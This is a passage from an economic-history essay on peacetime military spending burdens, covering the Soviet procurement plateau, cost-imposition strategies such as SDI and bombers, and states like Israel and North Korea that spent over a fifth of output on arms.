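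Soviet forces were growing all this time. The CIA's *Intelligence Assessment Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* puts real growth in military spending at 4 to 5 per cent a year between 1967 and 1977. The burden barely changed because output grew at nearly the same rate, as has happened in China over the past decade.

Economic growth then slowed from an average of 4 per cent a year between 1969 and 1975 to 2 per cent between 1975 and 1985, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Gorbachev's Economy*. If military spending had kept growing at 4.5 per cent a year, a burden of 14 per cent would have reached almost 18 per cent by 1985. The burden did not rise that far because Soviet weapons purchases had stopped growing.

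### The plateau in weapons procurement

The CIA took years to notice the slowdown. Until 1982 it reported that Soviet military spending was growing by 4 to 5 per cent a year, and it expected this to continue. In 1983, after rechecking its counts of weapons, it announced that procurement had been flat since 1976. Noren recalls that senior officials at the CIA and the Pentagon strongly resisted the finding because it came out just as President Reagan's military build-up was gathering speed. The joint estimate of 1986 moved the start of the slowdown back to 1974.

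These dates do not fit a race in which each side's budget follows the other's. The CIA's *A Dollar Cost Comparison of Soviet and US Defense Activities 1966-76* shows that American military spending fell in real terms after 1968 and was below its 1966 level from 1972. Soviet spending rose throughout those years. When American spending began rising again in the late 1970s, Soviet procurement was flat, and it stayed flat until 1984. The only Soviet increase that looks like a response was a burst of spending on aircraft and missiles in 1985–87. It came several years after the American build-up had begun, perhaps because a five-year plan takes time to change. Noren leaves open how far the American build-up caused this increase.

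Historians also have no agreed explanation for the plateau. The CIA suggested that the causes were production delays, shortages of energy and materials, and perhaps a decision to spend less. According to an unpublished draft, the slower growth was already part of the 1976–80 plan. The Los Angeles Times reported that Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director, suggested Soviet leaders may have thought the threat was manageable and existing purchases were sufficient. That would be a version of sufficiency, though at a very high level, since the factories still delivered about as much each year as in the mid-1970s and the stock of weapons could continue to grow.

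CIA research in 1988 found that Soviet weapons plans drew on intelligence about Western ones. Soviet designers may have answered a new American aircraft with one of their own, while the total budget followed domestic plans. In *The Burden of Soviet Defense*, Becker (1981) doubted that outside threats explained much of the long build-up, and attributed it to the leaders' priorities and a decision-making system that kept those priorities in place. In Richardson's equations, Becker's explanation corresponds to a weak reaction coefficient and a strong motive to arm whatever the rival does.

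### Whether arms slowed the economy

Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, find that Soviet economic growth between 1960 and 1989 was the worst in the world, after allowing for how much each country invested in equipment and education. They conclude that military spending "modestly contributed" to this poor growth, though in an earlier version of the paper they called the evidence for this tentative.

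Their main explanation is that the Soviet economy was bad at substituting machines for workers, so as the government invested more and more, each addition to the stock of machinery produced less than the one before. Suppose, for example, that the labour force is fixed and capital's share of output is initially 40 per cent. If machines can easily do workers' jobs (an elasticity of substitution of one), each doubling of the capital stock raises output by 32 per cent. If the elasticity is only 0.4, the first doubling raises output by 22 per cent, the second by 9 and the third by 3.

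Harrison gives another reason to doubt that arms caused the slowdown. A country that diverts resources from consumption to arms is poorer than it would otherwise be, but it can still grow as fast as before. If it diverts them from investment, growth falls for a time and then recovers, because each machine adds more to output when there are fewer of them. A military burden that had been level since 1960 therefore cannot easily explain why growth was still falling in 1980.

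The best reply is that the burden understates what the military took. The CIA's *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending in Rubles* found that arms absorbed about a third of the final output of the machinery and metalworking industry, which also had to equip civilian factories. The military also had first claim on scientists and engineers. Losing a third of its machinery and many of its best engineers could harm the economy more than losing 15 per cent of every resource.

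How much more the country would have produced depends on what civilian industry would have done with the resources the military used. If the government had halved arms production and the factories had switched smoothly, they could have supplied a quarter more civilian machinery. If that eventually gave the country a quarter more capital, output in the example above would rise by 9 per cent with easy substitution between capital and labour. With an elasticity of 0.4, and once capital had already doubled twice, it would rise by only 1.5 per cent. If Easterly and Fischer are right about why growth slowed, smaller armed forces would not have restored growth by freeing machinery for investment.

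The CIA's *Many Burdens of Defense* similarly concludes that moving resources from arms to investment might have been worth much less than moving them to consumption. It adds that moving military research into civilian work would have required drastic administrative reform. The argument about engineers still has some force, since better machines are worth more than more of the same ones. But a planning system that gave managers little reason to adopt new technology would have wasted much of the engineers' talent in civilian industry too.

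The burden's effect on consumers was clearer. In 1983 the average Soviet citizen consumed about a third as much as the average American. If consumption was roughly half of output, cutting the burden from 15 to 7.5 per cent of output would have allowed people to consume about 15 per cent more. This large gain would still have brought them to only about 38 per cent of the American level.

### Retrenchment and collapse

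A military burden that has been steady can still start to grow if the economy slows. Harrison describes a model by Murray Wolfson in which the Soviet government has to spend enough on arms to deter the United States, enough on investment to replace worn-out equipment, and enough on consumption to keep people loyal and working. If American military spending grows faster than Soviet output, arms take a larger share of that output each year, until the economy can no longer meet all three needs. The rise may be slow. If required arms spending starts at 15 per cent of output and grows by 3 per cent a year while output grows by 2 per cent, it takes about thirty years to reach 20 per cent of output.

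Soviet leaders foresaw the strain of the rivalry and chose to reduce its cost. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, argue that material pressures, including changes in how the rest of the world organized production, did much more to cause the Soviet retreat than most scholars had thought. They treat Gorbachev's new ideas largely as a product of those pressures. Trachtenberg, in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, draws on their work to note that the Soviet Union had already capped the growth of military spending before Gorbachev took office in 1985. English, in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, objects that Brooks and Wohlforth neglect the reformers around Gorbachev, who had their own reasons for wanting to end the confrontation.

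The two views are partly compatible. Economic pressure explains why some retreat was likely under almost any leader, but not why Gorbachev went as far as he did, since the state could have carried on for years with a flat weapons budget and slow growth. In 1984 the CIA expected it to do so, and thought widespread unrest by 1990 unlikely.

The military burden explains the collapse less well than it explains the retreat. Harrison points out that Gorbachev cut the military requirement to make room for consumption and investment, but the economy still began to collapse in 1990. If an unaffordable arms race had been the main cause, the cuts should have brought relief.

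Noren gives more weight to bad luck and bad policy. World energy prices, on which Soviet export earnings depended, fell after 1985. The Chernobyl nuclear accident followed in 1986 and an earthquake in Armenia in 1988, and poor weather reduced farm output by about 6 per cent between 1984 and 1987. Gorbachev at first favoured investment over living standards, and his campaign against alcohol reduced state revenue. Incomes then grew faster than the supply of goods, so shortages spread. His later reforms weakened the central plan before markets could replace it, and in 1991 the republics refused to fund the union's budget.

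Even the arms cuts did damage. The government ordered machinery plants to switch to consumer goods in the middle of a five-year plan, and output fell because the plants could not switch quickly. The military burden was thus one reason the government tried reforms that went wrong, and it left the country with fewer spare resources when they did. But a country with the same planning system and half the burden would have had most of the same problems.

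### What a state without voters could carry

The Soviet Union carried a military burden of about 15 per cent for thirty years, mostly in peacetime, and its economy grew in nearly all of them. That burden was one and a half times what Eisenhower thought the United States could bear over the long haul, and the Soviet population was much poorer than America's. Nothing in the record shows that 15 per cent was the most the Soviet Union could have borne. Its leaders stopped increasing weapons purchases in the mid-1970s, though no visible crisis forced them to.

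Even without elections, Soviet leaders could not cut consumption freely, because they relied on people to work and had to feed them tolerably well. In 1962, when rising military spending had overcommitted the economy, the government raised meat prices by 30 per cent and cut housing construction. But after the harvest failed the next year, it bought 11 million tons of foreign wheat and flour to spare the population the full shortage. Brezhnev later imported grain to provide the extra meat he had promised.

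Secrecy probably did more than dictatorship to keep the burden high. Gorbachev recalled that only two or three people could see the figures on the arms industry, and that even members of the Politburo, the country's ruling committee, could not. No Soviet finance minister could show the leadership what the armed services' plans would cost and ask it to choose, as Inskip had done with the British Cabinet in 1938. According to Harrison's *Secrets, Lies, and Half Truths*, Soviet leaders decided in principle in the autumn of 1986 to disclose more, but senior officers and officials delayed the disclosure for two and a half years. Gorbachev had already announced the cuts by the time a more realistic budget appeared in 1989.

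## Arming to exhaust a rival

The Soviet military burden was about twice the American one, and some American planners wanted to increase it. Cost imposition means choosing arms that cost a rival more to counter than they cost to buy. *Winning the Peace Through Cost Imposition* (Ekman 2014) describes the goal as a "hardship differential" in favour of the imposing side, which can include non-financial hardships. If the method worked well enough, a country could use a peacetime arms race to push its rival to total mobilization.

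### When forcing a rival to spend pays off

The same sum is a heavier burden on a small economy than on a large one, so a government has to compare costs as shares of output. An arms programme is worthwhile if the rival must spend a larger share of its output to restore its earlier security than the programme takes of the government's own. Suppose a large country produces 1,000 units a year and a smaller one produces 400. If the large country spends 10 units a year, or 1 per cent of its output, on a new weapon, the programme is worthwhile only if the smaller country must spend more than 4 units a year to restore its security.

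| Cost of the cheapest adequate answer (units a year) | Share of the smaller country's output (%) | Country with the heavier extra burden |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | the smaller, by 5 to 1 |
| 10 | 2.5 | the smaller, by 2.5 to 1 |
| 6 | 1.5 | the smaller, by 1.5 to 1 |
| 4 | 1 | neither |
| 1 | 0.25 | the larger, by 4 to 1 |
| No answer | 0 | the larger, which pays everything |

The large country comes out ahead even when its rival's response costs 6 units, which is less than the weapon costs. The smaller country would find this strategy much harder, because if it spent 4 units, it would have to make the large country spend more than 10.

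The smaller country can also leave the weapon unanswered, and it will if that does less harm than paying for an answer. Suppose it would lose security and influence worth 5 units a year by not answering. It will then spend up to 5 units on an answer, and if the cheapest one costs 20 it will buy nothing. A weapon that threatens little of value therefore can't force much spending, however hard it is to counter. Ekman calls this choice acquiescence and warns that it can leave a country dependent on allies or vulnerable if war comes.

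Exhausting a rival is expensive even at a favourable ratio. Suppose the smaller country already spends 15 per cent of its output on arms and each answer costs it 6 units. To push it to 40 per cent, the large country would need to run about 17 programmes at once, at a cost of 17 per cent of its own output. If each answer cost 20 units, five programmes would be enough, but only if the smaller country answered all five and paid for its answers out of consumption or investment. If it cut other weapons instead, its burden would not rise.

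### Marshall's long-term competition

Andrew Marshall emphasized the more realistic aim of getting the Soviet Union to spend its arms money on the wrong things. Marshall was an analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, and later headed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. He set out his framework in a secret report in April 1972. RAND's *Langfristiger Wettbewerb mit den Sowjets* (1972), a German translation of the report's summary, begins from the premise that the strategic arms competition would continue whatever came of arms control talks. The United States could not end the competition but could influence its character.

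Marshall wanted planners to identify where the United States had an advantage and where the Soviet Union had problems, then steer the competition into those areas. He thought the United States could probably force the Soviet Union to spend more in some areas, leaving less for forces that directly threatened Americans. He also worried that the United States might price itself out of the competition by building ever more expensive weapons and guarding too readily against unlikely dangers.

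Marshall rejected the idea that American and Soviet forces grew in close response to each other. He thought the more serious secret studies showed a slow and complicated interaction. This is a problem for cost imposition, which depends on the rival responding. Marshall proposed studying how Soviet organizations made decisions, so that American planners could predict which moves would provoke a response.

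Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, adopted the approach in 1986 under the name "competitive strategies". *New Competitive Strategies Tools and Methodologies* (Andre 1990) reviews the effort for the Pentagon. Planners had to work through at least three steps: an American move, the likely Soviet response and an American reply. They looked five to more than twenty years ahead. The aims included making existing Soviet weapons obsolete and shifting Soviet spending from offensive to defensive forces.

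The initiative had little time to achieve any of this. When Weinberger's office asked the armed services for examples, one replied that its current budget plan was a competitive strategy. By January 1989 the initiative had practically stopped. Its plans began five years ahead, so it can hardly have influenced the Soviet Union before Gorbachev announced his cuts in December 1988. Any success in exhausting the Soviet Union would have to have come from earlier decisions or other programmes.

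### Bombers and Soviet air defence

According to Andre, Weinberger cited American bombers in his reports to Congress as a competitive strategy that had already worked. Bombers can approach from many directions, so the defender needs aircraft, missiles and radars along its whole frontier. If it takes 200 interceptors to stop a raid, and those based in one region can cover only a tenth of the border, the defender needs 2,000 interceptors, while the attacker pays for a single raid. Late in the Cold War, the Soviet air defence force had some 2,200 interceptors, about 10,000 radars and thousands of anti-aircraft missiles, hardly any of which could threaten the United States.

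But the Soviet Union might have built much of this force anyway. The German invasion of 1941 had left its leaders determined to protect their territory, and air defence was a separate, prestigious armed service with its own claim on the budget. A strategist can exploit a rival's habit of buying air defences because it makes the rival predictable. The habit also makes the bombers' effect hard to measure, since the government may need little provocation to buy more.

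The cost to the United States is just as uncertain. It kept bombers mainly to deliver nuclear weapons, so provoking Soviet spending may have cost it almost nothing extra. But Andre quotes Marshall as recalling that "little detailed analysis" lay behind the decision in all the cases he knew of. The people involved thought the benefits were almost self-evident and made at most rough estimates of what each side would spend.

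If the aim was to divert Soviet spending, the bombers are still the better of the two standard cases, since a rouble spent on an interceptor was not available for a missile that could reach Chicago. They are a weak case of exhaustion, because total Soviet military spending stayed at about 15 per cent of output for three decades. The Soviet government seems to have funded most of any extra air defence prompted by the bombers from within that share.

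### Star Wars in the Soviet archives

In March 1983 President Reagan announced a research programme to find ways of destroying Soviet missiles in flight, partly with weapons in orbit. It became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". A popular account holds that SDI confronted the Soviet Union with a technological race it could not afford. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* tests this account against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party leadership on the defence industry.

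The Soviet government at first set out to match SDI. In July 1985 it approved one large programme for ground-based missile defences and another for weapons in space. Neither included a commitment to deploy anything, and many of the projects were years old. The space programme covered nearly every Soviet launcher and satellite, including the Mir space station, probably because the industry wanted more secure funding. The programme's laser weapon, Skif, dated from 1976. In May 1987 the Soviet Union launched a test version without a working weapon, but a software error kept it from reaching orbit. By September, work on the next one had stopped.

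A commission of Soviet scientists, soldiers and industry officials had concluded that even prototypes of laser and similar weapons were unlikely before about 2000. In the summer of 1987 the government approved a different response that relied mostly on proven technology. Missiles would burn their engines for a shorter time, rotate so that a laser could not keep heating one spot, and release better decoys. One design gave a heavy missile eight second stages, so the defence would face many targets early in the flight. Other weapons would attack the American satellites directly.

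By Soviet estimates, the anti-satellite programme of 1987 cost about 5 per cent as much as the ground-based defence programme of 1985, and less than 1 per cent as much as the space programme. These ratios make the anti-satellite programme look cheaper than it was, because the space programme included launchers and satellites that the Soviet Union would have bought anyway. Podvig also warns that Soviet cost figures are very unreliable. The ratios compare one Soviet option with another, so they do not show how much each dollar spent on SDI forced the Soviet Union to spend.

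Most projects in the Soviet response to the US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) never got beyond research on paper, and Podvig finds no evidence that SDI or this response substantially raised the Soviet defense burden. SDI also can't explain much of the burst of Soviet missile purchases in 1985–87, because Soviet planners did not expect to deploy missiles with countermeasures against SDI until about the mid-1990s.

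Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, writes in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* that he has always felt it played some part in ending the Cold War and in the Soviet collapse. It could have done so through diplomacy or morale without costing the Soviet Union much money. But Podvig argues that SDI delayed the arms talks, because Soviet leaders were reluctant to reduce their missiles while they feared an American defence. Once they had an affordable way to defeat one, they dropped the issue.

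### Arms competition as economic war

The theory behind the strategy is more persuasive than its best-known example. *Notes on Economic Warfare* (Wolfson, 1992) reprints a 1985 article that builds on a model by Michael Intriligator and D. Brito, who argued that an arms race need not lead to war as long as each side keeps enough weapons to deter the other. Wolfson accepted this for the sake of argument and added the cost of the weapons. Wolfson reasoned that if the Soviet Union had to match the United States to stay safe, the race would weaken it without a war.

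Wolfson and Farrell (1987), in *Economic Warfare between the Superpowers*, show that each side can exhaust the other by arming if their resources differ. A country with plenty of machinery can choose weapons that its rival can match only by taking scarce machines from civilian industry. A country with plenty of cheap labour can raise a large army that is expensive for a high-wage rival to match.

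The damage grows if the rival pays for its arms by cutting investment. Suppose the two countries in the earlier example must each spend another 20 units on arms, which is 2 per cent of the larger one's output and 5 per cent of the smaller one's. Both take the money from investment, and three units of investment normally add one unit to yearly output. Growth then falls by about 0.7 percentage points in the larger country and 1.7 in the smaller. If both had been growing at 3 per cent and keep diverting the same shares of output, after ten years the larger country's output would be 6 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been, and the smaller country's 15 per cent lower.

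This example assumes that the lost investment would have been productive. If Easterly and Fischer are right, Soviet investment was increasingly unproductive, so losing some of it did less harm than these figures suggest. The worst of the Soviet breakdown came after Gorbachev had begun cutting the military, so Wolfson was too confident when he wrote in 1992 that the breakdown had made the economic view of the Cold War almost a truism.

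Cost imposition becomes more dangerous as it gets closer to working. Wolfson and Farrell point out that a power losing the economic war might start a preventive war while it still had a chance. Moltke reasoned this way about Russia in 1914, although Russia was not trying to exhaust Germany. Other models similarly predict that states will fight to escape the cost of arms.

Wolfson and Farrell wanted economic as well as military arms control. Their *Foundations of A Theory of Economic Warfare and Arms Control* (1989) considers using fiscal controls to verify disarmament. That would require honest accounts, which the Soviet government did not publish.

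### Cheap attackers and expensive interceptors

American officers now often describe their country as the victim of cost imposition. Ekman reports that General Herbert Carlisle, who commanded American air forces in the Pacific, said in 2013 that the United States was losing this contest to China in air and missile defence.

The Golden Dome plan shows how much more a defender can have to spend than an attacker. Even the Congressional Budget Office's lower estimate for the orbiting interceptors works out at $80 billion or more for each missile they could stop. If a rival could add a missile for $1 billion, the defender would spend at least eighty times as much to counter it. China's economy is large enough to make that ratio ruinous for the United States. Against North Korea, the United States might still bear the smaller burden relative to its economy, since even the higher estimate averages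 only about 0.09 per cent of American output a year.

Cheap drones raise the same problem. If a defender uses a $2 million missile to shoot down each $50,000 drone, it spends 40 times as much as the attacker. Even with ten times the attacker's output, it would bear four times the burden relative to output. Firing may still be right if the drone would otherwise destroy a $100 million power station, but the defender has a strong reason to find a cheaper interceptor. If an interceptor drone costs $5,000 and hits half the time, the defender needs two on average for each attacking drone and spends a fifth as much as the attacker.

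Neither side fires these weapons in peacetime, so the burden depends on how many each thinks it must stockpile. A defender that insists on being able to stop every drone its rival could launch must match each increase, while one that protects only its most valuable sites can ignore many of them.

It is often hard to say which side is imposing costs on the other. Air University's *Cost Imposition in Strategic Competition and PRC Views of U.S. Systems* cites 2026 research that credits American aircraft carriers with driving China's massive investment in weapons to keep them away. But the United States pays for the carriers and their protection against those weapons, so China could also claim to be imposing costs. *Development and Analysis of Military Cost-Imposing Actions* (2024) offers a way to settle such questions by estimating what the rival would have to spend over many years to restore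 its overall effectiveness. This method compares whole budgets instead of the prices of single weapons.

### How often the strategy has worked

Some historians credit Britain with an earlier success because the *Dreadnought* imposed heavy costs on Germany. But Ekman notes that Britain also retired 150 ships and paid up to 30 per cent more for each new battleship than for one of the previous class. At least one assessment concluded that the two countries put equivalent resources into modernizing their navies.

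Germany ran short of money for its fleet, which makes its naval race with Britain the closest case to a successful attempt to exhaust a rival. But Germany's military burden was then only about 4 per cent, and it went on to spend more on its army. Britain had made Germany give up the naval race without exhausting Germany.

Ekman complains that histories of cost imposition tend to record only successes, count the costs incompletely and leave doubt about whether anyone planned the result. In *Do Economic Warfare and Sanctions Work?*, Broadberry and Harrison (2025) review three centuries of cases and find the effects similarly hard to isolate, because much else was usually changing at the same time. A deliberate attempt to exhaust a rival might therefore have contributed to its decline without leaving clear evidence. But none of the standard cases demonstrates that one country exhausted another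 in peacetime by making it spend on arms.

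## States that spent over a fifth of output on arms in peacetime

A few states have spent more than 20 per cent of output on their militaries without a full-scale war. The only great powers among them were the Soviet Union in the early 1950s, and Germany and Japan on the eve of the Second World War. Most of the others were in the Middle East.

Most of the figures come from copies of official data. HistorySaid's *Israel Military Spending 1970s* and its companion pages copy a World Bank series. RRojas Databank's *Defense Expenditures as a Share of Gross Domestic Product* reproduces a table that apparently comes from a CIA handbook. The U.S. Department of State's *World Military Expenditures and Arms Transfers 1998* (2000) gives yearly estimates for North Korea, although the department describes them as very rough.

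| State | Years above 20% | Peak (%) | Source of the peak | Certainty | What helped to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 1970–78, 1981 | 30.5 (1975) | HistorySaid | High, though the peak is uncertain by several points | American grants and loans, conscripts |
| North Korea | 1991–97, probably many since | 28.6 (1995) | U.S. Department of State | Low | Soviet aid until about 1990, conscripts, very low consumption |
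| Oman | 1975, 1976, 1978 | 25.0 (1975) | HistorySaid | Fair | Oil |
| Qatar | 1985 | 24.9 (1985) | HistorySaid | Low, since the figure nearly doubles in a year | Oil |
| Jordan | 1970, 1980 | 23.3 (1980) | RRojas Databank | Low | Arab and American aid |
| Saudi Arabia | 1985 | 22.7 (1985) | RRojas Databank | Low | Oil |
| Syria | 1985 | 21.8 (1985) | RRojas Databank | Low | Soviet arms on credit, Arab aid |

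Some of these years were not fully peaceful. Israel fought Egypt along the Suez Canal until August 1970 and fought Egypt and Syria in October 1973, with clashes on the Syrian front until the next spring. Oman fought rebels in its south until about 1976, and Jordan had a civil war in 1970.

Only Israel and North Korea clearly stayed above 20 per cent for several years in a row outside wartime. Saudi Arabia and Syria belong in the table only if the American figures are right, because the World Bank series puts both at about 17 per cent in 1985. The American figure for Israel that year, 20.3 per cent, is also well above the World Bank's 16.6, so the gap probably comes from different definitions or estimates of output. Jordan spent 20.5 per cent of output on arms in 1970 according to JTA's *Israel Has Highest Per Capita Spending for Defense*, which used American government data, but 18.5 per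 cent according to the World Bank series.

Egypt came close to spending a fifth of its output on arms in peacetime but probably never exceeded it. JTA's *Israel's, Egypt's Military Outlays Highest in the World* reported that the 1974–75 military budgets took almost half of GNP in Israel and almost a third in Egypt. The sums it printed work out at 41 per cent for Israel and 37 per cent for Egypt. Both percentages are probably too high, because the new budgets are divided by output in 1973, before a year of rapid inflation. In the World Bank series, Egypt's military spending peaked at 17.3 per cent of output in 1974.

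Iraq spent most heavily on arms during its war with Iran from 1980 to 1988, and there is no reliable figure for its years of peace. Eritrea kept a very large army after its war with Ethiopia ended in 2000, so a few of its postwar years may belong in the table. By 2019 it was spending about 10 per cent of output on arms, according to PRIA Technologies' copy of the CIA's World Factbook.

Secrecy makes better figures unlikely. The Middle East Democracy Center's *Black Box Military Budgets in the Arab World* found that only four Arab governments, not including Egypt or Iraq, had published all their military spending over a five-year period.

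### Who paid for the arms

Foreign aid lightened several of these burdens, as it does Ukraine's today. The United States financed part of Israel's defence budget, the Soviet Union sold Syria arms on easy credit, and richer Arab governments subsidized Jordan. Oil revenue has a similar effect, because a government can use it to buy fighter aircraft abroad without taxing its citizens or taking workers and steel from other industries. Saudi Arabia's burden of 17 per cent therefore displaced much less civilian production than the same burden would have in a country that made its own weapons.

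Military budgets understate the economic burden of conscription because they include a conscript's food and small wage but leave out what he would have produced as a civilian. North Korea had 1.1 million soldiers in a population of 21.3 million in 1997, or 5.2 per cent. If half the population worked, about a tenth of the workforce was in uniform. The encyclopedia entry *Military in the Middle East* puts the share of the population in the armed forces at the end of the 1970s at almost 1 per cent in Egypt and over 2 per cent in Jordan and Syria. North Korean soldiers also build roads and bring in harvests, which offsets some of the lost civilian output.

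### Israel after 1973

Israel's military burden rose mainly in steps, and the large ones came with wars. It reached 19.7 per cent of output after the 1967 war, according to Globes' *Second only to Ukraine*. In the World Bank series it rose from 20.4 per cent in 1972 to 27.9 in 1973, then peaked at 30.5 in 1975, after the fighting had ended but while Israel was still replacing its losses and enlarging its army. Other estimates of the peak range from 28.7 per cent (Globes) to 35 per cent (JCPA, an Israeli policy institute).

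The cost to the economy was severe. According to the Taub Center, an Israeli research institute, total public spending exceeded 70 per cent of GDP in seven of the eleven years between the 1973 war and 1984, and inflation reached 445 per cent in 1984. American aid covered only part of the defence bill. The Bank of Israel noted that even without the aid-financed part, defence took a larger share of GNP than in any other Western country. The bank's figures leave out costs such as the lost output of conscripts and the building of bomb shelters.

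The rising cost of oil also contributed to the crisis. The Bank of Israel put defence at a quarter of GNP in 1979–80, compared with 21–22 per cent in 1968–72. Over roughly the same period, the cost of oil rose from 1–2 per cent of GNP to at least 10 per cent. Oil therefore added about twice as much to the strain as the increase in defence spending. Before 1973, Israel had already spent more than 20 per cent of GNP on defence without very high inflation.

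Israel's military burden had fallen to 22.9 per cent of output by 1978, before the March 1979 peace treaty with Egypt. This was about the same as in 1970–71, so the first drop mostly reflects the end of postwar re-equipment. The treaty removed Israel's strongest enemy and let the burden fall below its prewar level. It averaged 18 per cent from 1979 to 1984, even though Israel invaded Lebanon in 1982. JCPA attributes much of the decline to growth, since military spending levelled off while the economy kept expanding.

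In 1985 the Israeli government cut its budget, froze wages and prices, and fixed the exchange rate. Inflation fell sharply, and military spending averaged 15 per cent of output from 1986 to 1989, according to HistorySaid's *Israel Military Spending 1980s*. After three years of defence cuts, the Bank of Israel warned that the armed forces might only be running down stocks they would have to rebuild. But military spending kept falling as a share of output, to about 4 per cent before the war that began in October 2023. *Israel's Defense Expenditure* (Even 2010) concludes that defence spending had endangered economic stability in the 1970s and 1980s but no longer did.

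### North Korea's burden on a shrinking economy

North Korea's leaders decided in the early 1960s to build up arms and the economy together. Kim Jong Un revived the policy in 2013 with nuclear weapons at its centre. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *North Korea Military Power* quotes him calling the nuclear force "a strategic and predominant goal" in January 2021. The military buildup has lasted six decades, but the economic one failed. The State Department's estimates show what happened when Soviet support ended. Money is in billions of 1997 dollars.

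| | 1987 | 1991 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean military spending | 7.4 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| North Korean GNP | 36.8 | 26.4 | 21.8 |
| North Korean burden (%) | 20.0 | 21.5 | 27.5 |
| South Korean military spending | 8.8 | 11.0 | 15.0 |
| South Korean burden (%) | 4.2 | 3.7 | 3.4 |

North Korea's military spending fell by 19 per cent but rose as a share of output, because output fell by 41 per cent. If output had held steady, military spending in 1997 would have been only 16 per cent of it. The share peaked in 1995, at the start of a famine that killed at least several hundred thousand people. The government protected its army as the economy collapsed, so the rising share is not evidence of an arms spiral.

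To spend as much on its military as South Korea did in 1997, North Korea would have had to devote 69 per cent of its output to it, roughly Germany's share in 1943. South Korea, meanwhile, raised its military spending by 71 per cent while the share of output it spent on the military fell. A nuclear force probably appealed to North Korea partly because it offered a way out of a conventional arms race that North Korea had no hope of winning.

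All of this rests on weak figures. The State Department has the burden at exactly 20.0 per cent for three years running, which suggests that analysts assumed a share and did not measure one. Later estimates are no firmer:

- The department's 2019 report put the burden at 13.4 to 23.3 per cent for 2007–17, depending on how one converts the currency, according to Kazinform's *N. Korea ranks №1 in military spending as percentage of GDP*.
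- IndexMundi's *Military expenditures* (2021) copies an edition of the CIA's World Factbook that gives 22 to 24 per cent for the same years, or about $4 billion a year.
- A later edition, in PRIA Technologies' copy, gives 20 to 30 per cent for 2010–20, but $7 billion to $11 billion a year.
- Readly (2024) carries a magazine report that the burden may have reached a third of GDP in 2022.

Estimated spending roughly doubled between the two Factbook editions while its share of output hardly changed, so the implied size of the economy must have roughly doubled too. North Korea's own figure is lower. It announced that defence would take nearly 16 per cent of state spending in 2024, which would be an even smaller share of output unless the state budget exceeds the whole economy. The country has probably spent more than 20 per cent of output on defence for most of the period since 1991, but nobody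 outside it can be confident of this.

### Rivals that rose together, briefly

The Arab–Israeli conflict is the best case for testing whether two sides drove up each other's military spending as a share of output. The table uses the World Bank series, taken from HistorySaid's pages on Israel, Egypt, Syria, Jordan and the 1985 ranking.

| Burden (% of GDP) | 1972 | 1975 | 1979 | 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
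| Israel | 20.4 | 30.5 | 19.4 | 16.6 |
| Egypt | 13.6 | 15.4 | 6.5 | 7.9 |
| Syria | 10.8 | 16.0 | 15.9 | 16.6 |
| Jordan | 18.4 | 15.3 | 12.2 | 10.1 |

Egypt, Israel and Syria, which fought the 1973 war, all spent a larger share of output on arms in 1975 than in 1972. Jordan, which sent only a small force to help Syria, spent a smaller share. Egypt's share later fell by more than half, mostly before its peace treaty with Israel, as its economy recovered. Syria did not make peace with Israel, and its share stayed at about 16 per cent.

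The burdens rose together because of the war, and peacetime rivalry afterwards only kept Syria's from falling. Israel also faced several enemies at once. The Israel Democracy Institute's *The Israel Defense Forces and the National Economy of Israel* found that from 1988 to 1995 Israel spent about as much on defence as Syria, Egypt, Jordan and Lebanon combined, though higher Israeli military pay accounts for part of that. A small country that tries to match a coalition can carry a very heavy burden while each of its enemies carries a lighter one.

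Rivalries in the region also intensified one another. MERIP's *Arms Sales and the Militarization of the Middle East* (1983) describes how American sales of F-4 fighters to Iran led, several years later, to sales of F-15s and radar aircraft to Saudi Arabia. Syria had to consider Iraq and Jordan as well as Israel. Military spending in the Middle East as a whole was 17.9 per cent of output in 1984, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *World Military Expenditures and Arms Transfers 1995* (1996). This was one and a half times the share in Eastern Europe, including the Soviet Union, although the war between Iran and Iraq raised the Middle Eastern average.

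### A ceiling or the end of the money

The peacetime cases cluster between 20 and 30 per cent. Countries at war spend far more, as Ukraine does today, which is the strongest evidence that this range is not a natural ceiling. Kuwait's military spending reached 101.9 per cent of GNP, by the State Department's estimate, in 1991, the year a coalition drove out the Iraqi army. It could spend more than it produced because it owned large investments abroad. Spending was still 77 per cent of GNP in 1992, when the fighting was over and Kuwait had only 12,000 soldiers, so much of the money must have gone on something other than its own army, probably war debts and new equipment.

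A shortage of money explains the Middle Eastern decline better than a fixed ceiling on military spending does. Oil prices collapsed in 1986, and the region's military spending fell by 22 per cent in real terms between 1984 and 1987, even though Iran and Iraq were still fighting. After a brief rise during the Gulf War, military spending was down to 7.7 per cent of output by 1994. MERIP's *Scuds versus Butter* argued in the early 1990s that economic pressure might restrain the region's arms race before its conflicts were resolved.

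Outside money only partly explains North Korea's military spending. Nearly all of the cut in that spending came by 1991, as Soviet support disappeared, so outside money affected how much the country could buy. But it then kept spending at about the same level for the rest of the decade, with little outside money, by letting its people go hungry.

North Korea may have been much closer to total mobilization than its military spending of 27.5 per cent of GNP suggests, because a state cannot spend the output its people need to survive. Some researchers therefore compare military spending with the output left after subsistence. Our World in Data's *Military spending as a share of GDP* (2025) describes such a measure, which subtracts up to $3 a day for each person, and notes that it makes the burdens of poor states look far heavier. In 1997, North Korea's GNP was about $1,020 per person, of which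 $281 went to the military. That was 43 per cent of what remained after subsistence at $1 a day, and 97 per cent at $2 a day. South Korea's burden by the $2 measure was under 4 per cent. The calculation is crude, because the dollar values are not fully comparable and the North Korean data are poor, but it suggests that North Korea, like the poorer countries of the First World War, was close to its physical limit.

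Israel was far from that limit. Its people were much richer than North Korea's, and a harsher government could have cut their consumption to pay for more arms. But that government would have had to do so without American help, and voters could have removed it. Israel also had much less reason to try after it made peace with Egypt in 1979.

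## Arms races in biology

Plants and animals have limited energy but no voters, finance ministers or treaties, so their arms races show how far competitive arming can go when physical limits are almost the only restraint.

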